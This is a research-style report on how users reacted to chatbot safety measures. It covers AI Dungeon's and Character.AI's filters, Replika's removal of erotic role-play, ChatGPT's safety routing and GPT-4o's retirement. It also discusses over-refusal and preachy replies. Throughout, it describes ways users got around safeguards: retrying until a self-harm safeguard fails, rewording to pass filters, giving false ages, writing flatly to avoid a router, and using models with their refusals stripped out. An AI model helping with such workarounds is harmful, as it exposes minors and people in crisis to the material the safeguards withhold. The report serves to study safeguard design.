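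Outside evidence on these changes is mixed. In August 2026, the research group Transluce reported that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly in less clear-cut cases, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. This is compatible with Nepal and colleagues' finding that models became less persistent, because a model can get better at recognising a crisis while also becoming quicker to stop suggesting outside help when the user doesn't want it. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of failures in another part of the system.

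### Which adaptations are dangerous

The most dangerous adaptation is to keep trying until a self-harm safeguard fails, because the user may then get the help that the refusal was meant to withhold. Developers shouldn't treat these attempts as a sign that the safeguard is too strict, but the attempts may still mean that the person needs support and didn't find it in the first reply.

Hiding distress is probably more common and much harder to detect. Nobody in the interviews described hiding it from a chatbot, but the man who felt watched had a reason to, and the psychologist's clients threatened to hide theirs from her. Safety summaries and Trusted Contact both depend on what people type. If users learn that mentioning a dark thought brings a lecture or a review by strangers, some will leave it out, and the system will treat them as safe. OpenAI could see fewer alarming messages and conclude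 that its users were doing better.

Moving to another service is dangerous mainly when a person at risk chooses one with weaker safeguards. The move to Gemini over a prayer looks more like a sign of an unmet need, as do attempts to clarify a harmless remark about alcohol. Declining a referral can be a sign of danger or of an unmet need. Someone may want to avoid all human contact at a dangerous moment, or may already have tried the service and found that they couldn't afford it.

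These groups are hard to compare using the available records. Tang and colleagues interviewed people who were well enough and willing to talk about their experience, while the lawsuits mostly concern the worst outcomes. People who called the hotline and got help are unlikely to appear in either. Developers could learn more if the chatbot asked why the suggested help is hard to use. The answer would help it choose a better referral, and answers from many conversations would show whether people reject help mostly because of cost, distance, fear of the police or something else.

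## Content filters in role-play and companion apps

Some companies sell chatbots as fictional characters or partners, and many customers want romance or sex from these chatbots. When such a company tightens its filter, it changes a product people have paid for and, for some of them, the personality of a partner. Latitude tightened the filter on its game AI Dungeon in 2021, Luka did the same on its companion app Replika in 2023, and Character.AI tightened its filter in stages up to late 2025. Each company was responding to a real danger involving children, but also angered adults who had nothing to do with it.

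### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and an AI model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched it in December 2019 and moved it to OpenAI's more powerful GPT-3 model in July 2020. Many players used it to write erotica. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), a player who had discovered a security flaw analysed 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit language in 31% of them.

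OpenAI made most of its customers filter out sexual content, but not Latitude, the maker of the game AI Dungeon. In April 2021, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had caught some players getting the game to write sexual stories about children, and it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's later apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, gives a slightly different account, in which Latitude learned of such stories and approached OpenAI. Latitude then had to either build its own filter in a hurry or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and ordinary fantasy violence.

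Latitude built its own filter and began testing it on 26 April without telling players, who saw only an error message that the AI didn't know what to say. They soon worked out roughly which subjects triggered it, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. But the filter also blocked innocent text, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. One player complained in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that a character who was a mother couldn't hug her children goodbye. Other players posted stories that the filter should have caught but missed.

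Many players accepted a ban on sexual content about children but expected the restrictions to spread. One wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept this ban, but that enforcement would keep expanding. This prediction was partly right, because although Latitude promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, OpenAI soon required it to use OpenAI's own filter, which blocked more than Latitude's rules did.

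Players were also angry that Latitude's staff would read private stories the filter had flagged, and might then look through the same player's other stories. One player, who used the game to deal with having been sexually assaulted as a child, compared the change to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". A filter looking for sexual content about children could easily have flagged that player's stories for staff to read.

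Players soon had more reason to worry about privacy. According to AI Dungeon's guidebook, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan in May 2021. OpenAI traced the leak to a contractor who was labelling text to help detect sexual content about children. Latitude says it hadn't known about or permitted this use of its data.

Latitude also banned some players for text the model had written. The model had learned from unsafe material in both OpenAI's training data and the stories Latitude added, and it sometimes produced banned content unprompted. A player's account history was therefore poor evidence of what the player wanted.

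In August 2021, Latitude stopped manually reviewing stories and agreed a new arrangement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) explains that requests caught by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models. Players got slower replies but could continue their stories. Anthropic's later fallback system is similar, but Latitude wanted to permit content that OpenAI's filter blocked because it was too broad. Latitude later changed its main AI provider and apologised for the bans, poor communication and privacy intrusion.

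### Where AI Dungeon's players went

Some players left for NovelAI, a rival that started within days of the announcement. It used an open model outside OpenAI's control and promised to encrypt users' stories. A Utah Business reporter watched its Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the product was ready to test. CoreWeave, the cloud company that ran NovelAI's models, later reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers after about three months.

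Neither source gives the number of these people who came from AI Dungeon or stopped playing it. Joining a Discord server is free, and CoreWeave described NovelAI's largest group of users as authors, some of whom may never have played AI Dungeon. But NovelAI let newcomers load their old story files and continue them, so it evidently expected people to move. AI Dungeon had about 20,000 players a day at the time, so it is plausible that several thousand left. Players' claims on social media that they had cancelled their subscriptions are anecdotal.

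The effect on safety depends on who left. An adult who moved because the game had blocked an innocent story got a service that worked. Someone who wanted sexual stories about children might now be writing them on a service that had promised not to read users' stories. The available figures don't distinguish between these two groups.

### Replika loses erotic role-play

Replika offers each user a single AI companion, who can be a friend, a romantic partner or a spouse. Subscribers paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life for benefits that included erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka added age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, without telling users beforehand.

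Replika companions that had flirted with users the day before began asking to change the subject. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who had spent three years with his companion and "married" her in the app before she began to rebuff him. Users weren't sure why their companions had changed or how long it would last. Some described it as sexual rejection, and moderators of Replika's Reddit community posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

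To measure the reaction, a team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). They used AI classifiers to label each post's emotional tone and a word list to find mentions of mental health problems.

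| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Part of the increase in negative posts came from the fourfold rise in posting, but the negative share also rose, from about 25% to 38% judging by the daily averages. The share didn't rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the increase well.

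The evidence of harm to mental health is weaker. It rests on 63 posts, and a word list can't diagnose anyone. People in distress may also have been more likely to post after the change than those who didn't mind it. But when the researchers checked 100 posts that a classifier had labelled as sad, 60 explicitly linked sadness to changes in the user's Replika. About five times as many posts mentioned refunds as mental health problems, so many users seem to have been reacting as customers as well as grieving partners.

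Posts labelled joyful increased too, which surprised the researchers. Many were jokes, fond memories or ways around the filter. A company that looked only at the emotional tone of posts could have mistaken some workarounds for satisfaction.

### Reversing the change

On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka offered the old version to everyone who had signed up before 1 February, restoring what existing customers had paid for. The cut-off date did not screen for age, so a 15-year-old who had joined in January would have qualified unless the new age checks caught them. Some minors were interested in romantic AI. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* describes a study of 29 people who used Replika's romantic partner mode, the youngest of whom was 16.

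De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether offering users a return to the old version helps. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Half imagined that the companion turned cold and rejected them, and the rest imagined that it stayed the same. Some in each group also learned that they could go back to the old version. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn.

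People who imagined an update that turned a companion cold rated how much they would mourn at 50.6 on average without the option to go back to the old version, and 39.0 with it. The option helped, but they still expected to mourn far more than people who had the same option and whose companion hadn't changed (16.2). Because the update was imagined and made the companion cold in general, these numbers may not apply to a real loss of erotic role-play. An app could avoid some of the problem with a narrower change, in which the companion declines sex but remains affectionate.

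The Reddit study shows how many posts mentioned refunds, but not how many people cancelled or where they went. For a separate survey, the researchers recruited users from communities that included "replika_uncensored" and "replikarefuge", so some users had at least gathered elsewhere to talk.

### Guessing whether the filter has changed

Users of these apps often can't tell whether the company has changed a filter or they have had an unlucky conversation. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examines 3,292 Reddit posts in which people described their own romantic or sexual involvement with AI. The posts came from 2,817 people in 24 communities between July 2017 and August 2025. About 94% of the posts were from five communities devoted to Replika or Character.AI.

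The researchers used software to group the posts by topic, then read samples to check and name the groups. They assigned 847 posts, or 25.7%, to "platform governance", which covers filters, moderation and company policy. The odds of a post falling into this group rose by about 36% a year. The 25.7% is only a rough measure of concern about filters, because the group also includes complaints about deleted chats and unreachable companies. It also leaves out some posts about companions turning cold after an update, which went into a separate group for technical problems.

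One poster asked whether the filter had been "reinforced" that month, because sex with a companion had been possible the month before and now even kissing her neck wasn't. Others blamed shorter or shallower replies on hidden censorship or a new model. Some bought a subscription hoping to restore the intimacy and were disappointed. A few thought human moderators were influencing the bot's replies in real time.

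Shorter replies are weak evidence of censorship, because a new model can also cause them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which companies changed, restricted or closed AI companions. In one case, Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, and users then found their characters repetitive, less talkative and unlike their old selves. The paper classifies this as a change of model, not a restriction, because users could still do everything they had done before.

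Users who blame censorship will look for an app with looser rules, while those who blame the new model may only want the old one back. Chang and colleagues found many requests for alternative apps, usually ones that allowed more erotic content. Several posters had abandoned an app because they couldn't understand its rules or reach its staff, but they generally didn't give up on romance with AI. The researchers don't report how many people left. A company that announced what it had and hadn't changed could at least keep the customers who were leaving because they wrongly believed it had added a restriction.

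### Character.AI's filter

Character.AI hosts millions of characters written by its users, including anime heroes and jealous boyfriends. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined 1,468 of the most popular characters and found that 63% were set up for an intimate relationship with the user. They also studied 2,078 Reddit posts about the app.

Some posters complained that new safety filters blocked even cuddling and kissing. Others complained that characters became sexual or violent when they didn't want that. Some users still got explicit scenes past the filter and posted screenshots. A stricter filter would have helped the users who got unwanted content but annoyed those who already found the filter too strict. Letting adults choose what they see would probably serve both groups better, but only if the company knew which users were adults.

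Character.AI also policed the characters themselves inconsistently. The researchers found one described as a "pedophile" and reported it to the company, which still hadn't removed it several months later. A user whose role-played kiss had just been blocked might reasonably conclude that the filter targeted the wrong things.

### Limits on minors

Character.AI had good reason to worry about age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied discussions among 4,172 users of its official Discord community and found that half of the most engaged were aged 13 to 17. People who join a company's Discord are unusually keen, so that proportion may not hold for all of the app's more than 20 million monthly users. The app's rules admitted anyone aged 13 or over, or 16 or over in Europe. Teenagers used it for comfort, storytelling and exploring their identity,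 as well as romance.

After the suicide of a 14-year-old user, the company faced intense legal and regulatory pressure. It introduced a separate version for teenagers with less romantic and mature content. In late October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat. It first limited their chats to two hours a day, then ended them on 25 November.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports young people's views on such restrictions in companion chatbots. Some wanted platforms to block sexual material for younger users without taking away emotional support and creative writing. One described a character that began flirting, then continued with sexual language and unwanted touching in the story even after the user said they were underage. The user had told the truth about their age and still got no protection. This false negative is a strong argument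 for a filter that works independently of the character.

Another person stopped using an app when it asked them to verify their face, because they feared that someone might hack or identify them. The person could be an adult protecting their privacy or a minor avoiding an age check, and the company couldn't tell which from the abandoned account alone.

Many workarounds mean different things depending on who uses them. An adult who rewords a love scene until the filter lets it through may be correcting a false positive. If a 14-year-old does the same thing, or enters a false date of birth, the safeguard has failed. The number of such attempts measures how much teenagers want the content, but it doesn't show that they should have it. A teenager who instead complains openly about losing a creative outlet may be pointing to a real drawback of the rule.

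A company needs to know users' ages to interpret these signals, and checking ages drives away some of the users it is trying to understand. Some teenagers may have moved to apps with no age check, but none of these studies measures how many did so after November 2025.

### What the restrictions cost users

The best comparison across companies comes from Do and colleagues, who analysed 19 of their 30 cases using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities. They compared the 90 days before each change with the 14 days after it, and used three unrelated or less affected communities to adjust for wider trends. Right after a change, the odds that a post contained language associated with anxiety rose by about 10% on average, compared with about 6% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal thoughts. The likely range for suicidal language just includes no change.

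Reactions were worse when a company removed something the relationship depended on, such as romantic conversation or the companion itself. The odds of suicidal language then rose 46% more than after other changes, and the odds of language expressing loneliness rose 35% more. Loneliness also jumped more (49%) when users had no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old version for a while. Immediate reactions were not clearly different when users got inadequate notice, though signs of depression grew somewhat faster over the following days.

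These figures describe posts, not diagnoses, and 19 cases are few for comparing so many features. Except for shutdowns and similar losses of access, the researchers included only changes that had provoked documented complaints, so the averages probably exaggerate the effect of a typical update. They found no clear sign that changes affecting vulnerable groups, including minors, had worse effects, but adults' posts in the same communities could easily hide a strong reaction among teenagers.

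The study also can't measure the harm that the restrictions prevented. A child who never received a sexual message doesn't appear in the data, while an adult who lost a companion may post about it for weeks. The results therefore give little reason to stop protecting minors, but fairly good reason to do it with more care. In all five cases where a company narrowed what users could discuss or role-play, it gave them no adequate notice, and in four it gave them no practical help with the change. One of the five was ChatGPT's safety routing, which also affected people attached to GPT-4o.

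Announcing a filter in advance would give people who want abusive material time to save it or move to another service. That might justify blocking sexual stories about children without warning, but it doesn't justify suddenly removing a legal feature that adults had paid for. Luka could have suspended the feature in Italy while it explained its plans to users elsewhere.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

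Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The announcement came almost a year after the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s. The timing doesn't show whether this decision or the content filter contributed to the bankruptcy, though losing many of its keenest users is unlikely to have helped the company.

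Character.AI's users now faced a new owner as well as new rules. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) covered objections to selling users' conversations. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the service would keep running and user data would transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

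That exception protects teenagers' privacy, but it probably also means they lose their remaining characters and conversations. Minors who claimed to be adults to get around the age limits may still have their conversations passed to the buyer along with the adults' data, unless the company has identified them as minors.

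## ChatGPT's safety routing and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some people grew attached to one of its models, GPT-4o, much as Replika users did to their companions. Between August 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, brought it back, began rerouting some of its users' messages to other models, and then retired it. Users who objected organised on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Only the rerouting was clearly a safety measure, so the campaign is an imperfect guide to what users thought of it.

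### From removal to retirement

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes ChatGPT's default and GPT-4o disappears |
| 8–12 August 2025 | OpenAI promises to bring GPT-4o back, then restores it for all paying users |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces safety routing |
| 27 September 2025 | After complaints, OpenAI confirms that it has started testing routing |
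| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that the older models vanished from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing list of models by having GPT-5 pick the right one for each request. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return. On 12 August, he promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it again, but users got 15 days' notice when it did.

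Some users still had access to GPT-4o after its retirement in February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could use it in Custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) until 3 April. It also stayed available through the API. But according to Wu, OpenAI withdrew the API counterpart of the ChatGPT version on 17 February, and the newest fixed version left was from November 2024. People who switched to the API after that got an older model than the one they had used in ChatGPT.

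### How a message changed models

GPT-5 came with a router, a system that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said OpenAI would soon use the router for safety too. Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

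The router chose a model for each message separately. Someone who had selected GPT-4o might describe an ordinary day at work and get a reply from GPT-4o. If their next message mentioned feeling hopeless, a GPT-5 model could answer it, and GPT-4o might answer the one after that. The style of the replies could therefore change just as the conversation became personal.

On 3 October, OpenAI began sending these messages to the faster GPT-5 Instant because, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it had trained that model to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. The notes list no further change to safety routing up to August 2026, so its present status is unclear.

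### What users noticed

ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* described paying customers who could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". The Decoder reported that users had identified a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" and found that it answered even harmless messages if they were emotional or personal.

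Part of that report relied on *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025). Lex, a pseudonymous user, examined 48 of their own exchanges, using technical data that showed which model wrote each reply. In one pair of exchanges, Lex asked for a summary of the previous answer. The model Lex had selected answered the neutral request, while the safety model answered the one that praised the chatbot and called it by a pet name. Lex concluded that the router was screening for affection rather than distress. One person's chats can't establish that, and the earlier messages might have affected the result, but OpenAI could easily have checked the claim against its own logs.

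Most users had less information, and their accounts conflict. *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, said the interface still displayed GPT-4o while GPT-5 was answering. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, another forum user asked why a label saying "GPT-5 used" had appeared. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a third user still suspected a bug, even though support staff had told them about the routing test.

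Users also blamed routing for other disappointments. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a writer complained that GPT-4o's fiction had lost its realism in emotionally tense scenes, and another user attributed this to silent routing. That user may have been right, since a filter could mistake such scenes for signs of distress. But once people know that a service can switch models without telling them, they can blame any bad reply on a switch.

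### Whether the routing was secret

OpenAI had announced the policy 25 days before it confirmed the test, and had said that it would override the user's choice of model. Lex and The Decoder both noted that the announcement mentioned acute distress, whereas Nick Turley's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), referred to "sensitive and emotional topics" in general. The difference is smaller than the critics suggest, because OpenAI had given acute distress only as an example.

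The users' complaint is stronger for individual replies. To discover a switch, they had to suspect one and ask ChatGPT which model was active. That question was a new message, so ChatGPT might name the model answering it instead of the one that wrote the odd reply. Users would not have had to guess if OpenAI had labeled each rerouted reply, as Anthropic later did with Claude's fallback answers.

Even a good detector would reroute some harmless messages, because dangerous ones are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges this and estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 45 of the 50 with such signs and about 1,000 others, so roughly 96% of the flagged messages would be false alarms. The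 real router screens for more than suicidal thoughts, and its error rates may be different, but most of the people it affected were probably not in danger.

### A campaign of voice

Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, published on X by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, classified 57,419 of them as clear enough to code and assigned a main theme where possible.

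| Main theme | Posts | Share of coded posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and trust in the company | 8,787 | 15.30% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 8,548 | 14.89% |
| Organising the campaign | 6,262 | 10.91% |
| User rights and AI governance | 5,566 | 9.69% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 5,439 | 9.47% |
| Interventions such as routing and safety limits | 4,540 | 7.91% |
| How OpenAI managed the transition | 3,861 | 6.72% |
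| Alternatives and ways to switch | 1,331 | 2.32% |
| No clear main theme | 13,085 | 22.79% |

In Hirschman's terms, this looks like voice far more than exit. Posts about OpenAI's response outnumbered posts about alternatives by more than six to one, and some of the posts about alternatives came from people who planned to stay with OpenAI and use GPT-4o through the API.

Many users mentioned other models to explain why they were protesting. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Routing and safety limits were the main theme of 7.91% of posts, but this undercounts the posts that raised them, because each post could have only one main theme. When Wu coded demands separately, 5,746 posts, or 10% of the total, called for an end to interventions in the model's behaviour.

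These posts are weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general, because the hashtag is itself a call for OpenAI to keep the model. Someone who cancelled in August and moved to Claude had little reason to use the hashtag the following February. Wu also excluded replies, where people may have been more likely to swap practical advice about switching. The posts therefore can't show how many users left, protested or got used to GPT-5.

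The percentages are also shares of posts, not of people. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, and someone who posted daily throughout the period would count more than 240 times as much as someone who posted once.

Errors in the automated coding are a smaller worry. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement between a human coder and the majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coding of themes hasn't been checked this way, and more than a fifth of the posts had no clear theme. But if a tenth of those posts were really about alternatives, the share about alternatives would rise only to 4.6%. Miscoding probably doesn't explain why there was so little talk of leaving, but the absence of people who had already left might.

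### Why users protested instead of leaving

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) suggests another explanation. The study covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, so it concerns the first removal, not the routing. Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both.

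Some of the attached users believed their companion couldn't exist anywhere else. One, whose companion was named Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Switching to a rival service would have meant starting again with a stranger, so Lai argues that voice was the only option left. People who used GPT-4o for work had more practical reasons to object. One, who described it as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden loss a "huge blow".

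Lai also argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights 27.7% of the time, compared with 14.9% for other posts. The figure was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of them. Both measures relied on word lists, and a complaint about being forced is already close to a complaint about rights. The argument is plausible, and it would apply even more to routing, which overrode a choice that users thought they had won back. But the study can't show that people would have protested less if OpenAI had given them a choice.

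### Whether later models lost empathy

Many protesters said the newer models were cold, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported shortly before the retirement that this was part of the reason for the revolt. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the claim in March by comparing GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman ran each model five times through 14 scripted conversations, including ones with a lonely retiree, a person having panic attacks and a 17-year-old who self-harmed. An automated tool then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

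| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the other two changes are statistically significant. The newer models were better at detecting danger. In the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o's average crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

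The pattern reversed for advice safety, which measures whether a model avoids harmful advice and leaves professional matters to professionals. GPT-4o, the model users remembered as warm, was the most cautious on this measure. In the panic attack conversation, it scored 9.68, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

These results count against the claim that the newer models stopped recognising and acknowledging feelings, but they don't settle the argument. Every model averaged close to 9 for empathy, so the tool may not be sensitive enough to detect what users missed about GPT-4o. One of the researchers founded the company that owns the tool, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human ratings. Keeman and Keeman also used the API with an instruction to be warm, whereas the protesters were using ChatGPT, often with months of past conversations and, from September, with safety routing.

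Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remember its best moments. This explanation is weak because GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true but makes the idea hard to test.

A simpler possibility is that the tone changed while the empathy scores did not. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its retirement announcement that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and said this influenced the personality of later models. Some of the distance was also deliberate, because OpenAI trains its newer models to encourage real-world relationships when someone seems too attached. In its published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT replies kindly that it is there to add to the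 good things people offer, not replace them. A lonely user could feel rejected by that reply even if an automated judge reasonably gave it a high score for empathy.

### OpenAI's reasons for the changes

OpenAI gave most of its safety reasons in 2025. In August, it said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, and that it gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April because it made the model too flattering.

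In October, OpenAI described emotional reliance as a pattern in which someone may become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Clinicians compared replies in difficult conversations of this kind and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health reviews, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but the evidence that there was one is fairly convincing.

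OpenAI mentioned none of this when it announced the retirement. It said that its newer models now had the improvements users had asked for, that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users would probably be hundreds of thousands of people. Willison put its audience at 700 million people a week in August 2025, though fewer than that use it on any given day. The percentage also seems to count free users, but OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection were probably only a few percent of GPT-4o's remaining users.

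### What a developer should conclude from a small, loud protest

The number of protesters is weak evidence of whether a safeguard is right. Some users described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid for people with disabilities or chronic illness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. If so, its removal could seriously harm a few people without affecting average satisfaction. But OpenAI shouldn't keep a model that often misses signs of danger just because thousands of users want it back.

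Some of the protesters may have been the people the safeguard is meant to protect, since a person who relies too heavily on a model is likely to fight for it. But a developer who dismissed the protesters for that reason could dismiss any objection the same way, however well founded. Many of them were complaining about work, consent or honesty, and nobody can work out from OpenAI's 0.15% figure how many were unhealthily attached.

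Wu's collection includes 27,560 posts that made a demand. In 46% of them, protesters wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility. In 42%, they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only 1% did they want compensation or some other specific remedy. OpenAI could have met many of the demands for openness without weakening the safeguard by labelling rerouted replies and describing in general terms what triggers a switch.

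Describing the triggers could help a distressed person avoid the router by writing in a flatter tone. That is a risk, but users can learn the same thing by trial and error, as Lex's two summary requests suggest. Making the replacement model's replies less jarring would give people less reason to hide their distress.

OpenAI can determine whether the router is too sensitive much better than the campaign can. It could have clinicians review a random sample of rerouted messages, without telling them which model wrote each reply, and judge whether the switch helped. If most of the messages were harmless and the new replies were no better, the threshold would be too low. If the switch often improved replies to people in trouble, OpenAI would have good reason to keep it despite the complaints, and publishing the result would give critics better evidence to debate than screenshots.

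OpenAI seems to have acted on complaints about excessive caution. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* quotes Altman admitting that tighter rules had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users". In the retirement announcement, OpenAI promised to address unnecessary refusals and preachy responses, and in March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce needless dead ends and caveats, citing user feedback. It is impossible to say how much of this came from #keep4o.

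## Moving to less restricted models

Most #keep4o posters were trying to change OpenAI's mind, but users can also switch to a model that refuses less. Nobody has measured how many people do this after a refusal. The evidence covers which models people prefer and how many alternatives exist, and both are easy to mistake for a count of people who switched.

### Demand for models that refuse less

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare replies from two models and pick the one they prefer. They estimated a discrete choice model, which assumes that people choose whatever is worth most to them and works backwards from many choices to what they value. In the textbook version, the chance of choosing model A over model B depends on the value V that each reply has for the user:

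chance of choosing A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

A better answer raises V and a refusal lowers it. Kireyev and Vitorino also model the user's earlier choice between a safe prompt and a risky one that some models may refuse. A study of replies alone would miss anyone who stopped asking because they expected a refusal.

Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares than open-source models, but refuse more often. Weaker open-source models can therefore compete for risky prompts. They predict that if every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated, with proprietary models gaining.

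For example, suppose people prefer a proprietary model's answers to an open-source rival's 70% of the time, and one prompt in five is risky. The proprietary model refuses half of the risky prompts, the rival answers everything, and people always prefer an answer to a refusal. The proprietary model then wins 35% of the risky prompts and 63% of all prompts. If both models refused the same prompts, or neither refused any, it would win 70% of the prompts that got an answer. A uniform policy, strict or lax, helps the better model because the rival can no longer win by answering prompts that the better model refuses.

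The direction of this prediction is believable, but it rests on choices that had almost no consequences for users. Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) found that people on the same platform vote heavily against refusals. Someone who leaves a service, however, may lose their chat history and get worse answers to everything else, so the votes probably overstate how readily people would leave. A uniform policy would also be hard to enforce on open-weight models, since anyone can download one and alter it.

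### Counting uncensored models

Many people have deliberately removed the trained refusals from open-weight models and published the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a census of these models on Hugging Face. The researchers searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything published by 15 known producers. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold a model or dataset). GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

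The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

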